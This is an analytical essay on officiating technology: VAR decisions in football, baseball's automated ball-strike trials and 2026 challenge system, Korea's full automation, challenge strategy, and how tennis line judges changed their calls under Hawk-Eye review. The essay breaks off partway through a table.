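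Sports Mole counts 118 VAR errors since 2022 in the panel's figures and blames the officials, not the technology. Better officials would help, but with the same officials the league can reduce missed interventions only by lowering the threshold for intervening, which would bring more reviews and probably more wrongly changed decisions. Few people in the game want a lower threshold. In a survey of clubs, managers, captains and broadcasters, 65% were happy with the high threshold and another 20% wanted it higher.

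### How leagues have voted

In June 2024 the Premier League's clubs voted on a proposal by Wolverhampton Wanderers to abolish VAR. Wolves argued that a small gain in accuracy was not worth the damage to the spirit of the game. The proposal needed 14 of the 20 votes and got only Wolves' own. The clubs chose to improve the system instead. For the following season, the league planned to keep the high threshold under a new name, "Referee's Call", show more information on stadium screens, and introduce semi-automated offside technology, which it expected to save 31 seconds per check.

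Sweden's football association dropped its plans for VAR in 2024 because most clubs in the top two divisions opposed it. Members hold the majority of votes in Swedish clubs, and many had campaigned against the system.

Norway introduced VAR in 2023, and supporters protested by throwing tennis balls and fishcakes onto pitches. In January 2025 the clubs in the top two divisions voted 19 to 13 to recommend scrapping it. Two months later the national federation's general assembly, where many other clubs also vote, decided by 321 to 129 to keep it. Researchers at the University of Agder have defended the system, pointing out that most Norwegian matches with VAR had no delay.

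The results probably differed more because of who had a vote than because of how well VAR worked. Wolves accepted that VAR made decisions more accurate but still wanted to abolish it, so better accuracy figures would not have changed their minds.

### What happens at the monitor

Referees nearly always do what the VAR recommends, although the Premier League says they keep "full authority" at the monitor and UEFA describes the referee as "always responsible for the final decision".

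Walker and colleagues went through match reports for all 1,520 Premier League matches from 2021/22 to 2024/25 and found that referees visited the monitor 250 times. In five cases, the referee hadn't seen the incident and so had no decision to change. In the other 245, referees changed their decision 233 times (95%) and kept it 12 times.

This doesn't prove that the referee's authority is a formality, because VARs are supposed to recommend a review only when the referee has made a clear mistake. If 95 of every 100 recommendations were right, a referee who always followed them would reverse 100 decisions, and one who judged every incident perfectly would reverse 95. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what referees do when the VAR is wrong.

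The KMI panel's figures give a rough estimate of how often referees resist bad advice from the VAR. Between 2022/23 and 2025/26, referees rejected the VAR's advice 12 times, and the panel thought they were right in nine of those cases. Over the same period, VAR interventions turned 24 correct decisions into wrong ones. Referees therefore resisted nine of 33 pieces of bad advice, or 27%. They wrongly rejected good advice only three times. The numbers are small and depend on the panel's opinions, and some of the 24 changes may not have involved the monitor. Still, referees seem to exercise some independent judgement but to stop only a minority of the VAR's mistakes.

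Referees have plausible reasons to follow the VAR's advice. By the time they reach the screen, a colleague has told them that they have probably made a clear error and has chosen the footage that shows it. A referee who refuses the advice and turns out to be wrong will also get most of the blame. These decisions can affect a title race. In May 2026, referee Chris Kavanagh followed the VAR's advice and disallowed a West Ham goal against Arsenal. Had he refused, Arsenal would have drawn 1–1 and led Manchester City by only three points, according to the Miami Herald's *2025–26 Premier League Table Without VAR*. Arsenal went on to win the league. The panel did not list the decision among the season's errors.

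Who gives the advice seems to matter too. Walker and colleagues cite a study by Garretsen, Stoker and Alessie of the top Dutch league, which found that younger, less experienced and lower-ranked VARs recommended more interventions and that referees were more likely to dismiss their advice. The referees may have been deferring to seniority, or junior VARs may have recommended reviews in weaker cases.

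Walker and colleagues also suspect that the home crowd influences referees, because nine of the 12 decisions that referees kept after review concerned the home team. They suggest moving the monitor into the tunnel, away from the supporters. The evidence for crowd influence is thin. About 60% of all reviewed decisions concerned the home team, so nine or more out of 12 would do so by chance nearly a quarter of the time. A decision that concerns the home team also isn't necessarily in its favour.

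The VAR has the most influence before any review, when deciding whether the referee should see the footage. Of the 25 VAR errors in 2025/26, 20 were failures to intervene, so in most of these cases the referee never got the chance to reconsider. The protocol also lets referees start a review themselves if they suspect they have missed something serious. The referee of the Arsenal match suspected this and told the VAR, but left it to the VAR to decide whether he should look.

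## Why did Major League Baseball choose challenges over a fully automated strike zone?

Football kept the referee in charge partly because many of its decisions call for judgement. In baseball, a machine can rule on every pitch once the league has defined a strike zone. Major League Baseball (MLB) tested full automation from 2019 to 2024, then chose to let the machine rule only when a player asks. The tracking had some early faults, but the harder problem was finding a zone that players would accept and that didn't change the game in ways the league disliked.

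### The Atlantic League, 2019

The trials began in July 2019 at the all-star game of the Atlantic League, an independent professional league that tested new rules for MLB. According to Sports Business Daily (2019), a radar system called TrackMan measured each pitch, and software on a laptop used the coordinates to call it a ball or a strike. The plate umpire heard the call through an earpiece and announced it. Umpires could override the machine, according to Letters Blogatory's *The robot umpire*.

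The league began with the textbook strike zone, and the machine called strikes on pitches so high that batters could hardly hit them. After five or six days, MLB lowered the top of the zone by a few inches. Even then, the machine called far more high strikes than umpires had. Baseball America's *Imperfections And All, Robo Umps Make Significant Impact* describes how pitcher Michael Bowden threw a fastball above his catcher's eye level, saw it called a strike, and threw the next one to the same place for another. He struck out three batters with nine pitches, the fewest possible.

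Pitchers who relied on the edges of the plate did worse when TrackMan called balls and strikes, because it didn't widen the zone for a pitcher who kept hitting the same spot. Frank Viola, a coach who had been a leading pitcher in the 1980s, said that if he hit the same low outside spot for three innings, umpires would start to give him another half inch.

The radar also broke down often enough to need its own rule. If it failed for two or more batters while one team was batting, the umpire had to call pitches by eye for the other team's half of the inning too. Teams couldn't appeal the machine's calls. They also didn't know its exact zone for each batter, so pitchers had to work that out from the calls.

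### Too many walks, then too many strikeouts

In 2021 MLB moved the tests to a low-level minor league, where clubs develop young players. Walks rose sharply and games got longer. Halfway through the season, the league lowered the top of the strike zone by three and a half inches, widened the zone, and began judging pitches at the middle of the plate instead of the front, according to Baseball America's *The Automated Strike Zone Is Slightly Different At Triple-A in 2023* (2023).

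The automated strike zone reached Triple-A, the level just below the majors, in 2022. The zone there was 19 inches wide, two inches wider than the plate, and this time strikeouts rose sharply.

MLB also introduced challenges in 2022, partly in response to concerns about the automated zone. Players won 43.8% of their challenges in 359 Single-A games and 48.3% in 91 Triple-A games, according to *New automated ball-strike system a hit in the AFL*. A challenge system makes the exact shape of the automated zone less important, because the machine applies it only to the few pitches that players dispute.

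### Two systems in the same week

The most useful evidence comes from Triple-A in 2023 and the first half of 2024. Two teams normally played each other six times in a week. The machine called every pitch in the first three games, and umpires called them, subject to challenge, in the last three. Because the same teams played under both systems, usually within days, the comparison is close to a proper experiment.

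Baseball America's *Triple-A Pitch Data Shows Robo Ump Strike Zone Didn't Work As Hoped* (2024) compared the results:

| | Full automation, 2023 | Challenges, 2023 | Full automation, 2024 | Challenges, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batters who walked | 12.30% | 10.45% | 11.78% | 11.01% |
| Batters who struck out | 22.61% | 23.87% | 22.81% | 23.39% |
| Batters who hit a home run | 3.07% | 2.80% | 3.30% | 2.84% |
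| Earned runs per nine innings, per team | 5.18 | 4.73 | 5.21 | 4.86 |

Full automation produced about 1.4 extra walks per game in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024, assuming about 75 batters come to the plate in a game. In between, MLB raised the top of the zone from 51% to 53.5% of the batter's height, a difference of 1.8 inches for a six-foot batter. Because the number of extra walks fell by more than half with that change, most of those in 2023 were probably due to the zone MLB had chosen rather than to automation itself.

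Some of the remaining gap may arise because umpires adjust their calls to the count and machines don't. Fukai (2026), in *Lee & Ko*, summarises a study by Kichang Lee and JeongGil Ko of 1.2 million pitches in South Korea's top league, before and after it automated its calls. On pitches at the edge of the zone, human umpires were 17 percentage points less likely to call a strike at 0–2 than at 0–0, and 6.6 points more likely at 3–0 than at 0–0. Under automation both differences almost disappeared. Calling more strikes at 3–0 prevents some walks, so a machine that treats every count alike will tend to produce more walks, even with a zone of the same average size.

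MLB also says the extra walks made games drag. A walk replaces a possible out, so it usually brings up another batter, which adds a little over two minutes. By that rough estimate, full automation added about three minutes per game in 2023 and just over one minute in 2024. Challenges also take time, and in MLB's 2025 spring trial they added 57 seconds to the average game. Time was therefore a weak reason to prefer challenges by 2024, when the zones were closer.

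The surveys gave MLB a stronger reason. The 2024 figures come from league documents that Wang and colleagues obtained:

| Who answered | Challenges | Human umpires alone | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-A players and coaches, May 2023 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Players and coaches, 2024 | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Fans, 2024 | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Fans at spring games, 2025 | 69% | 31% | Not an option |

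Support for full automation among players and coaches was half as high in 2024 as in 2023. Support for challenges was also slightly lower, and more people wanted umpires alone, though the two surveys may not have covered the same group. MLB's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), reports the 69% figure from spring 2025 as support for full automation. That appears to be a mistake, because the table in MLB's original announcement labels it "Challenge".

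On June 25, 2024, MLB ended full automation in Triple-A and began using challenges in every game. *Triple-A to employ challenge system over full ABS for rest of season* (2024) explains that players, staff and fans had come to prefer challenges. A few weeks later, Commissioner Rob Manfred called the technology "good to a 100th of an inch", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robot umpire challenge system could be tested next spring training* (2024). League officials later put the median error at 0.17 inches, so he overstated its accuracy, but his confidence suggests that doubts about the tracking weren't the main reason for the change.

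MLB then had to decide how many challenges to allow. When each team had three, the two teams together made 5.8 challenges per game. When each had two, they made 3.9. In surveys at Triple-A games, 71% of fans wanted no more than four challenges per game in total. Games stayed within that limit 62% of the time when teams had two challenges each and 30% of the time when they had three.

### Pitch framing

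The main skill that full automation would remove is pitch framing. When a pitch arrives just outside the strike zone, the catcher moves the glove and body slightly while catching it, so that it seems to be inside the zone. The umpire, crouching behind the catcher, has a fraction of a second to judge, so a smooth catch can get a ball called a strike. Clubs value catchers who do this well, and catchers spend years learning it.

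Framing, in which a catcher receives a pitch so that it looks like a strike, has no effect on a machine that measures the ball before it reaches the glove. Under a challenge system, framing still works unless the batter notices and has a challenge left. Batters rarely overturned called strikes in the 2025 spring trial. They challenged 4.4% of the strikes called against them and won half of those challenges, so about 98% of called strikes stood, though most of those were correct anyway.

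Some people in baseball don't think pitch framing deserves protection. In CBS News' *MLB approves robot umpires as part of challenge system next season* (2025), the former manager Bobby Valentine objected that "people get paid for cheating" when catchers move a pitch to fool the umpire. Preserving the skill is odd in a system meant to correct umpires' mistakes, because framing is meant to cause them. But players see it as part of the craft, and careers depend on it.

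Wang and colleagues identify four considerations behind the design of MLB's system: what the technology could do, the league's economic interests, continuity with the way umpires already called pitches, and gamesmanship, by which they mean the tactics players use in the grey area between cheating and fair play. They use the first three mainly to explain the shape of the zone, and gamesmanship to explain why the league chose challenges. Framing is one such tactic, and the challenge system created another, deciding when to risk a challenge.

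The other three considerations also favour challenges. If the tracking fails, an umpire has already made a call. The economic interest was in attracting viewers, not saving on equipment, and the extra walks under full automation worked against that. Because umpires still call every pitch, most of the familiar called strike zone survives. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025) identifies a legal obstacle as well, arguing that the protection American labour law gives the umpires' union could make full automation hard to introduce.

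### The vote and the 2026 rules

MLB tried the challenge system with major-league players during 2025 spring training, using the zone it would later adopt. The tracking failed on four of 88,534 pitches. Players won 60% of their challenges in the first three innings but only 43% in the seventh and eighth.

On September 23, 2025, a committee of six club representatives, four players and one umpire approved the challenge system for 2026. The vote was 9–2, according to the Washington Examiner's *MLB to implement robot umpires for 2026 season* (2025). The Journal's *MLB will use robot umpires in 2026* reports that all six club representatives and three players voted in favour, the players after hearing support from 22 of the 30 teams. The fourth player and the umpire must have cast the two votes against. The players could not have blocked the change because the clubs had a majority on their own,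 but Manfred called the players' strong preference for challenges over full automation "a key factor" in the design.

The rules are as follows:

| Question | Rule for 2026 |
|---|---|
| How many challenges does a team get? | Two at the start of the game. It loses one only if the machine confirms the umpire's call. |
| Who may challenge? | The batter, the pitcher or the catcher, and nobody else. |
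| How and when? | By tapping the cap or helmet within about two seconds of the call, with no help from team-mates or the dugout, where the rest of the team sits. |
| What happens in extra innings, when the score is tied after nine? | A team that starts an extra inning with no challenges left gets one. |
| Who sees the result? | Everyone. An animation appears on the stadium's video board and on the broadcast. |
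| When can't players challenge? | When a fielder is filling in as pitcher, or after a video replay review. |
| What if the system didn't track the pitch? | The umpire's call stands and the team keeps its challenge. |

If a play follows the pitch, such as a runner trying to steal a base, a player may wait until the play ends to challenge. For example, a runner might reach third base safely on a pitch called ball four, and the catcher's challenge might then change the call to strike three. The batter is out, but the runner stays at third because the wrong call didn't affect the catcher's chance to throw the runner out.

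Players can't use outside help when deciding whether to challenge, but someone watching the broadcast might see where the pitch went and signal to them. To enforce the ban, MLB delays its public pitch data and the broadcast images that show the strike zone, and it reviews video of every challenge for suspicious behaviour. Clubs have added their own rules, and some don't let pitchers challenge at all.

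### Full automation in Korea

South Korea's top league, the KBO, chose full automation instead. It tested automated calls in its minor league as early as 2020, and in October 2023 its board decided to automate every ball and strike call from the following season. The plate umpire only repeats the call heard through an earpiece. Teams have heard the same audio since umpires tried to cover up a wrong announcement in April 2024. They can object if the umpire announces a call incorrectly, but they cannot challenge the machine's call.

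Teams soon complained that the zone differed between stadiums. In April 2024 the KBO tested the system at all nine of its ballparks by firing balls from a pitching machine at a memory-foam board with the strike zone drawn on it, so that marks in the foam showed where each ball had gone. *KBO touts accuracy of automated ball-strike system following tests* (Yoo, 2024) reports an average error of 4.5 mm horizontally and 4.4 mm vertically, about the same as the median error MLB officials reported. In the first 185 games, the system failed to track 21 of 55,026 pitches, or roughly one every nine games.

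The league said the tests showed the system was consistent, but players still disagree. In May 2026, Park Min-woo of the NC Dinos said the zone was different at every stadium and "changes every day" (Starnews, 2026). In *'If the players hadn't been pushed this far,' KBO's lack of communication* (Kim, 2026), a club official said that in some stadiums a pitch in the same place could register farther inside one day than the day before. Most clubs check the official results against other tracking data. The club official said some foreign pitchers had lost their jobs because they couldn't cope with the changes.

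The published averages can't settle this dispute. An average error of 4.5 mm could come from a system whose errors are scattered evenly, or from one that errs to the left all evening and to the right the next day. Pitchers would barely notice scattered errors but might well notice a consistent error in one direction. The official also named Gocheok Sky Dome as the most accurate stadium, although it had the largest horizontal error of the nine in the league's tests. Clubs can be wrong too, since they assume another tracking system is correct. Regular figures from each stadium, showing the direction of the errors as well as their size, would be much better evidence.

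Korean players also object to the shape of the zone. Umpires used to call a zone with rounded corners, but the machine's zone is a rectangle, so it calls strikes on corner pitches that batters never had to hit before. The club official told Kim that rounding the corners would be technically easy but that the league had never discussed it.

The KBO has changed the height of its strike zone. In 2024 the top was at 56.35% of the batter's height and the bottom at 27.64%, and the zone extended 2 cm beyond the plate on each side. For a batter 180 cm tall, that made it about 18% larger than the zone MLB later adopted. For 2025 the KBO moved the whole zone down by 0.6% of the batter's height, or about 1 cm, according to The Korea Herald (2025). The Korea Times reported that by early May the shift had turned 164 high strikes into balls and 202 low balls into strikes.

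Korean players can't contest individual pitches, but they may have more influence over the next change to the strike zone. According to *선수협 박해민 신임 회장, 첫 과제는 ABS* (길, 2026), the league has told players that it plans to lower the top of the zone for 2027. Park Hae-min, the new head of the players' association, said players would discuss the plan early in spring training and give the league their view in time to try the new zone in exhibition games. He called the change a very sensitive matter because it affects both batters and pitchers, and said players didn't yet seem to be for or against it.

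Kim reports that players are asking for improvements rather than a return to human calls, and fans seem content. In a league survey covered in *'Machines Don't Lie' ABS awareness overwhelming 94.6%* (Park, 2026), 81% thought the recent changes to the game had been positive, although the question covered the new pitch clock as well as automated calls.

### Should the machine call every pitch?

The best argument for full automation is that challenges leave most mistakes in place. CBS News cites an estimate that major-league umpires get about 94% of pitches right. In the 2025 spring trial, umpires called about 158 pitches per game, so at that rate they would have missed nine or ten, of which players corrected about two. A better-informed team would correct more, but it could still run out of challenges and then lose when an obvious ball is called strike three.

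Full automation also treats players equally. Researchers have linked umpires' errors to the count, the pitcher's reputation and race. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that umpires' calls still varied with the count in the first season of challenges, although differences linked to players' status narrowed. Players can't remove a bias like this by challenging one pitch at a time.

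The increase in walks is a weaker objection than MLB suggests, because a league can enlarge or reshape the zone. The loss of framing is not a decisive objection either. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* points out that every rule change makes some skills less valuable, and argues that changes made for fairness have often improved the game.

The best argument for challenges is that nobody has yet drawn an automated zone that works well on every pitch. MLB changed its zone almost every year between 2019 and 2024, and Korea is still changing its own after three seasons. If a league misjudges the corners under full automation, the mistake affects every pitch thrown there, but under a challenge system it matters only when a player asks for a ruling, which happened on 2.6% of called pitches in the spring trial.

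With challenges, the umpire who made the call might also be able to explain it. In *이건 진짜 아니다, 국제 경쟁력 떨어져* (길, 2026), Choi Ji-man, a Korean batter who spent eight seasons in the major leagues, said that when he asked umpires in Korea how a pitch could be a strike, many told him they didn't know either. This advantage is limited, because once a player challenges, the machine's ruling is as final in America as it is in Korea.

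Some people also value an umpire's discretion. *The robot umpire*, written by a lawyer, imagines a game in which the visitors lead 12–0 in the ninth inning and the home team's struggling pitcher needs one more strike to end the visitors' turn at bat. The next pitch just misses, and the author thinks it would be inhuman not to want the umpire to call it a strike for the pitcher's sake. Full automation would rule out that call, but a challenge system lets it stand if the batter doesn't challenge it.

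## What did baseball's first season of ball-strike challenges show?

Players challenged 10,557 ball and strike calls in Major League Baseball's 2026 regular season, an average of 4.35 per game. The machine overturned 5,686 of them, or 54%. According to Blum, catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Pitchers rarely used the system, making only 92 of the 4,452 challenges listed up to mid-June in Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

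Players challenged more as the season went on. *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026), a statistical study of challenge strategy, reports 4.2 challenges per game before the All-Star break in mid-July and 4.6 after it. The success rate also rose slightly, from about 53% to 55%, even though players who challenge more often usually have to include weaker cases. Players were probably learning where the edges of the automated zone were. Aaron Boone, the New York Yankees' manager, called challenging "a new muscle for players to learn".

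In the playoffs, Philadelphia catcher J. T. Realmuto made the first challenge to end a postseason game.

### How many wrong calls did players correct?

The overturn rate doesn't show what share of all mistakes the players corrected. To estimate that, we also need the number of called pitches and the umpires' error rate.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues' data contain about 146 called pitches per game, and players overturned 2.34 calls per game. Umpires' error rate is less certain. Michael Hill of MLB put their accuracy at 93.5% about two weeks into the season, according to Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026). FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* gives 92.8% for 2025. Neither figure is a full-season measurement against the 2026 zone, so the table also includes a more generous figure.

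| Umpires' error rate | Wrong calls per game | Share that players corrected | Error rate after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (hypothetical) | 7.3 | 32% | 3.4% |
| 6.5% (Hill, April 2026) | 9.5 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 7.2% (FanGraphs, 2025) | 10.5 | 22% | 5.6% |

Players therefore corrected roughly a quarter of the umpires' mistakes. If Hill's figure already counted overturned calls as correct, the umpires' original error rate was about 8.1% and players corrected only a fifth of them. Some of the calls counted as wrong were so close that the tracking could have been mistaken.

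This is about what people expected from the trials. FanGraphs applied the spring training success rate to the 2025 season and estimated that challenges would have removed 5,074 missed calls. Players removed 12% more than that in 2026.

The mistakes that players corrected were more important than average. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues measured importance in expected runs, the average number of runs a team scores in the rest of an inning from a given situation. In 983 games after the All-Star break, correctable mistakes were worth 1.35 runs per game, counting both teams, and players recovered 0.45, or about a third. Each corrected call was worth 0.18 runs, compared with about 0.13 for each mistake that stood, assuming umpires made 9.5 mistakes per game.

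Running out of challenges explains only some of the mistakes that stood. Lee and colleagues looked at calls made while the wronged team still had a challenge. Batters challenged only about 19% to 30% of calls that were wrong by one to three inches, and the fielding side challenged about 31% to 65%. Both sides challenged smaller mistakes less often, so at these rates challenges would correct roughly a quarter of all mistakes.

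Players' main difficulty seems to be that they can't see exactly where the pitch went. Lee and colleagues made two estimates of each call's chance of being overturned, one from the pitch's exact location and one from the information players could have at the time. Challenge rates varied by only about 6 percentage points over the middle range of the location-based estimate, but by about 21 over a similar range of the one based on players' information. Even with that information, players let many calls stand that they had good reason to doubt.

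Using a model, Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate that a batter's judgement of a close pitch has a standard deviation of 2.9 inches, about the width of a baseball, compared with 1.8 inches for the fielding side. These figures also include inconsistency in how players act on what they see. Catchers face the pitch as it arrives and handle hundreds a week, so it isn't surprising that they challenge more successfully than batters.

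Players also get little feedback about the zone, because they receive a machine ruling only on the pitches they challenge. Korean teams receive a ruling on every pitch, and Lee and colleagues report that some teams relay pitch locations to players with hand signals or a numbered board.

Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge when it succeeds, so the limit matters only because players are sometimes wrong about where the ball went. If they were always right, a team could correct every umpire's mistake with its original two challenges.

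### When a challenge is worth the risk

Because teams are limited to two challenges, a player who suspects the umpire is wrong must also judge whether this call is a better use of a challenge than one that may come later, and has about two seconds to decide.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues use the rule that Abramitzky and colleagues used for tennis, but measure the stakes in expected runs. A player should challenge if *q* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*), where *q* is the probability that the machine will overturn the call, *G* is the expected runs gained if it does, and *L* is the value of the challenge the team will lose if it doesn't.

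They calculated *G* from the average runs that followed each of the 288 combinations of runners, outs and count in the 2023 to 2025 seasons. They based *q* on how often umpires' calls are wrong at that count, adjusted for the player's impression of the pitch.

*L* is harder to calculate because it depends on calls that haven't happened yet. The researchers used earlier games to work out which calls usually follow each stage of a game. They then compared the runs a team could expect to recover from those calls, if it used its challenges well, with its present number of challenges and with one fewer. *L* is smaller when a team has two challenges left than when it has one. In the first inning, a home batter should be at least 47% sure that a call is wrong before challenging it with two challenges left, and 61% sure with one, if the correction is worth 0.10 runs.

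In one example, Kansas City's Starling Marte had a full count against the Los Angeles Dodgers in the first inning, with two outs and runners on first and second. The umpire called strike three, ending the inning. Tracking data put the pitch 2.4 inches outside the zone, but Marte didn't challenge.

Ball four would have loaded the bases, a gain of 0.782 expected runs over the end of the inning. Losing one of two challenges at that point would have cost 0.090. Marte therefore needed a chance of success of only

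0.090 ÷ (0.782 + 0.090) = 10.3%.

A batter who saw the pitch exactly where the cameras placed it would have had about a 39% chance of winning a challenge. The chance was that low, even though the pitch missed the strike zone by more than two inches, because umpires get most called strikes right and a batter can easily misjudge the location by that much. On average, the challenge would have gained 0.39 × 0.782 runs and lost 0.61 × 0.090, for a net gain of about 0.25 runs, so Marte should have challenged even if he thought the umpire was probably right.

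Cincinnati's Nathaniel Lowe, by contrast, probably made a poor decision that happened to work. Also in the first inning, with two outs and nobody on base, he challenged a first-pitch strike and won. Changing the count from 0–1 to 1–0 was worth only 0.032 runs, so he needed to be 73% sure the call was wrong to justify the challenge. Players should almost never challenge a pitch in that location, according to the model.

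Players as a group did take more risks when there was more to gain or less to lose. In Baseball Reference's figures through mid-June, they won 59% of challenges on the first pitch to a batter and 38% on full counts. They won 61% in the first inning and 41% in the ninth, when there is little reason to save a challenge.

They didn't take enough risks, according to Pipping-Gamón and colleagues. The researchers built their strategy from 1,442 games before the All-Star break and tested it on the 983 games after it:

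| Per game, both teams | What players did | Recommended strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Share overturned | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Expected runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 |

The strategy would have lost more challenges but recovered 18.5% more runs. By this measure, baseball players got 84% of the benefit available to them, while tennis players in the early years of Hawk-Eye got 97%. The two models aren't strictly comparable, but a lower figure is plausible for baseball because players can't see the edges of the strike zone as they can see the lines on a tennis court.

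The improvement is about 0.084 runs per game (95% interval 0.065 to 0.103), or about seven runs per team over a 162-game season. Baseball analysts usually count ten runs as about one win, so the best possible strategy might win a team one extra game every season or two. The test also left every later pitch as it happened, although an overturned call would have changed what followed. No batter can calculate *L* in two seconds, so a club would have to turn the model into simple advice, such as challenging doubtful third strikes with runners on base and not challenging first pitches with the bases empty.

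A high success rate can therefore be a sign of too much caution. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers with at least 75. Milwaukee's William Contreras won only 57% but challenged 185 times, and his challenges prevented an estimated 5.2 runs, more than any other catcher's. Early in the season, TSN (2026) found that the Boston Red Sox were near the top of the league in runs gained per challenge but ranked 28th in total value because they challenged so rarely.

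### Should correction depend on skill?

By Baseball Savant's calculations, Cincinnati gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges in 2026, while Cleveland lost a net 13.4. The gap of about 30 runs is worth roughly three wins, which can decide whether a team reaches the playoffs.

Luck explains part of that gap. An average team won about 190 challenges, worth about 0.18 runs each. If the number and value of successful challenges varied at random, the luckiest and unluckiest of 30 equally skilled teams would finish roughly 7 to 10 runs above and below average. Cincinnati and Cleveland were further apart than that, so skill probably contributed too, but much less than 30 runs.

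The net figures also seem to include what teams lost when their opponents won challenges. Three Chicago Cubs batters, Seiya Suzuki, Ian Happ and Michael Busch, lost an estimated 16 runs combined to these challenges, and the Cubs finished with a net loss of 4.6 runs. The batters' losses were fair, because the umpire had wrongly called strikes balls. A negative total can therefore partly reflect how well a team's opponents overturned calls that had wrongly favored it.

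Challenge skill didn't decide the championship. Milwaukee and Tampa Bay reached the World Series after ranking 20th and 25th in challenge value, and Cleveland made the playoffs despite ranking last.

The system is arguably fair between teams, since they all start with the same two challenges and their players can practise using them. The old arrangement also rewarded skill in dealing with umpires. TSN reported that the 30 best pitch framers in 2025 gained their teams an average of 0.7 runs per 100 innings.

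The system is harder to defend as fair to individual players, because team-mates share the challenges. A batter who is wrongly called out in the eighth inning may have no remedy because a team-mate guessed badly in the second. Awful Announcing (2026) reports that Gary Cohen, who commentates on New York Mets games, wanted managers to step in after MJ Melendez challenged a 1–1 pitch in the second inning of a game against Detroit. Cohen complained that hitters were losing their team's challenges early, when little was at stake. His advice is usually good, but if managers restrict challenges to important moments, players will have to accept even more calls they know are wrong.

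The system also helps pitchers more than batters. In Pipping-Gamón and colleagues' test games, batting teams lost 0.70 runs per game to wrongly called strikes, and their challenges recovered 26% of that. Fielding teams lost 0.65 runs to wrongly called balls and recovered 42%. The difference matters to a hitter whose statistics and salary depend on those calls, but it doesn't favour one club over another because every team both bats and fields.

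A limited right to challenge is fair in that both teams start a game with the same chance to use it. But it can't ensure that every player gets the call the rules require, and greater skill among players would help only somewhat. Even the recommended strategy recovered 40% of the runs at stake.

### Walks, game time and arguments

Deseret News (2026) reports that by early May 2026, batters had walked in 9.9% of their turns at bat, the highest rate since 1950. It links the increase to a tighter strike zone.

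Overturned calls account for almost none of the increase in walks. Baseball Reference's figures to mid-June imply that batters won about 144 challenges that turned a strike into ball four, while catchers and pitchers won about 141 that took ball four away. The increase must have come mostly from pitches that nobody challenged. Umpires called fewer strikes outside the zone in 2026, and players adapted. Houston manager Joe Espada said that batters had become more selective and that pitchers had to throw more aggressively in the zone.

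Challenges took little time. Each added about 14 seconds in the 2025 spring trial, and at that rate the 2026 average of 4.35 challenges per game would have added about one minute. Following the recommended strategy would raise the average to over six and add about 25 seconds more, although most Triple-A fans wanted no more than four challenges per game.

The right to challenge hasn't ended arguments over the strike zone. In a game between Boston and Cincinnati, umpire C. B. Bucknor twice in a row called strike three on Eugenio Suárez, who challenged and overturned both calls. Players challenged six more of Bucknor's calls and won four. The umpires still ejected Boston's manager, Alex Cora, who also objected to the strike zone, according to Front Office Sports (2026). A manager can't request a challenge, and a team that has used up its challenges can only complain. But Detroit manager A. J.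 Hinch said the benches had become quieter, according to Bleacher Report. One ejection and one manager's impression aren't enough to show whether ejections rose or fell.

### What the league might review next

Early in the season, Commissioner Rob Manfred judged the system a success, mainly as entertainment. "What actually surprised me is how popular this is with fans," he said, describing how everyone in the stadium watches the screen during a challenge (Front Office Sports, 2026). Players had made only 932 challenges by then, less than a tenth of the season's total. His remarks are evidence that fans enjoyed the reviews, but fans could enjoy a system just as much if it corrected far fewer mistakes.

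The next call to be reviewed may be the checked swing, when a batter starts to swing and tries to stop. If the umpire decides the batter swung, the pitch is a strike even if it was outside the strike zone. TSN's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (2026) reports that reviews of these calls helped hitters in minor-league tests. Checked-swing review was still only a potential rule change in November 2026.

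Checked-swing reviews could offset some of the advantage that pitch challenges give the fielding side. A camera can measure how far the bat moved, but the league would have to decide how far counts as a swing, just as it had to decide where the strike zone ended.

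## How do officials change their calls when a machine can overrule them?

A challenge corrects a single call, but knowing that players can challenge may change how officials make all their other calls. In baseball's 2026 season, challenges corrected about 1.6 of every hundred ball and strike calls. A rise or fall of 1.6 percentage points in umpires' own accuracy would have had as large an effect as all the challenges combined.

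Officials can respond in two ways. They can judge more accurately, for example by concentrating harder, or they can lean towards one answer when they are unsure. Leaning exchanges one kind of mistake for another. Suppose a line judge thinks there is a probability *p* that a ball was out. Let *A* be the cost to the judge of wrongly calling a ball out, and *B* the cost of wrongly calling one in. The judge does best to call "out" only if

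*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*).

If a wrong "out" and a wrong "in" are equally bad, the judge will call a ball out when they think it is more than 50% likely to be out. If a wrong "out" becomes twice as bad as a wrong "in", that threshold rises to 67%. The judge will then make fewer wrong "out" calls and more wrong "in" calls, even though they see the ball just as well as before.

### The closest calls in tennis

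Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, looked for both kinds of change in tennis. The November 2026 version of their study covers 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008. In 109 of these, at seven tournaments, Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball landed but players couldn't challenge calls. In the other 589, at 28 tournaments, they could.

Hawk-Eye's records don't include the officials' calls, so the researchers had to infer them. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, an official must have wrongly called it in or let it go. If a first serve landed in and a second serve followed, an official must have called the first one out. The researchers recovered the calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned by adding challenge records that Abramitzky and colleagues had collected from umpires' sheets. A check against video of 43 matches showed that they had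 attached 136 of 144 challenges to the right point. The data don't show whether a line judge or the chair umpire made a call, so the researchers treat the officials as a team.

Before review, officials got only 0.6% of all bounces wrong, but they got 13.9% wrong when the ball landed within 100 mm of a line and 32.9% when it landed within 20 mm. Once players could challenge, officials became more willing to call the closest balls in. They had called 43% of balls within 20 mm of a line in, and this rose to 49%. The study's figures imply roughly these error rates:

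| Balls within 20 mm of a line | Before review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Landed out, but officials called them in | 25% | 34% |
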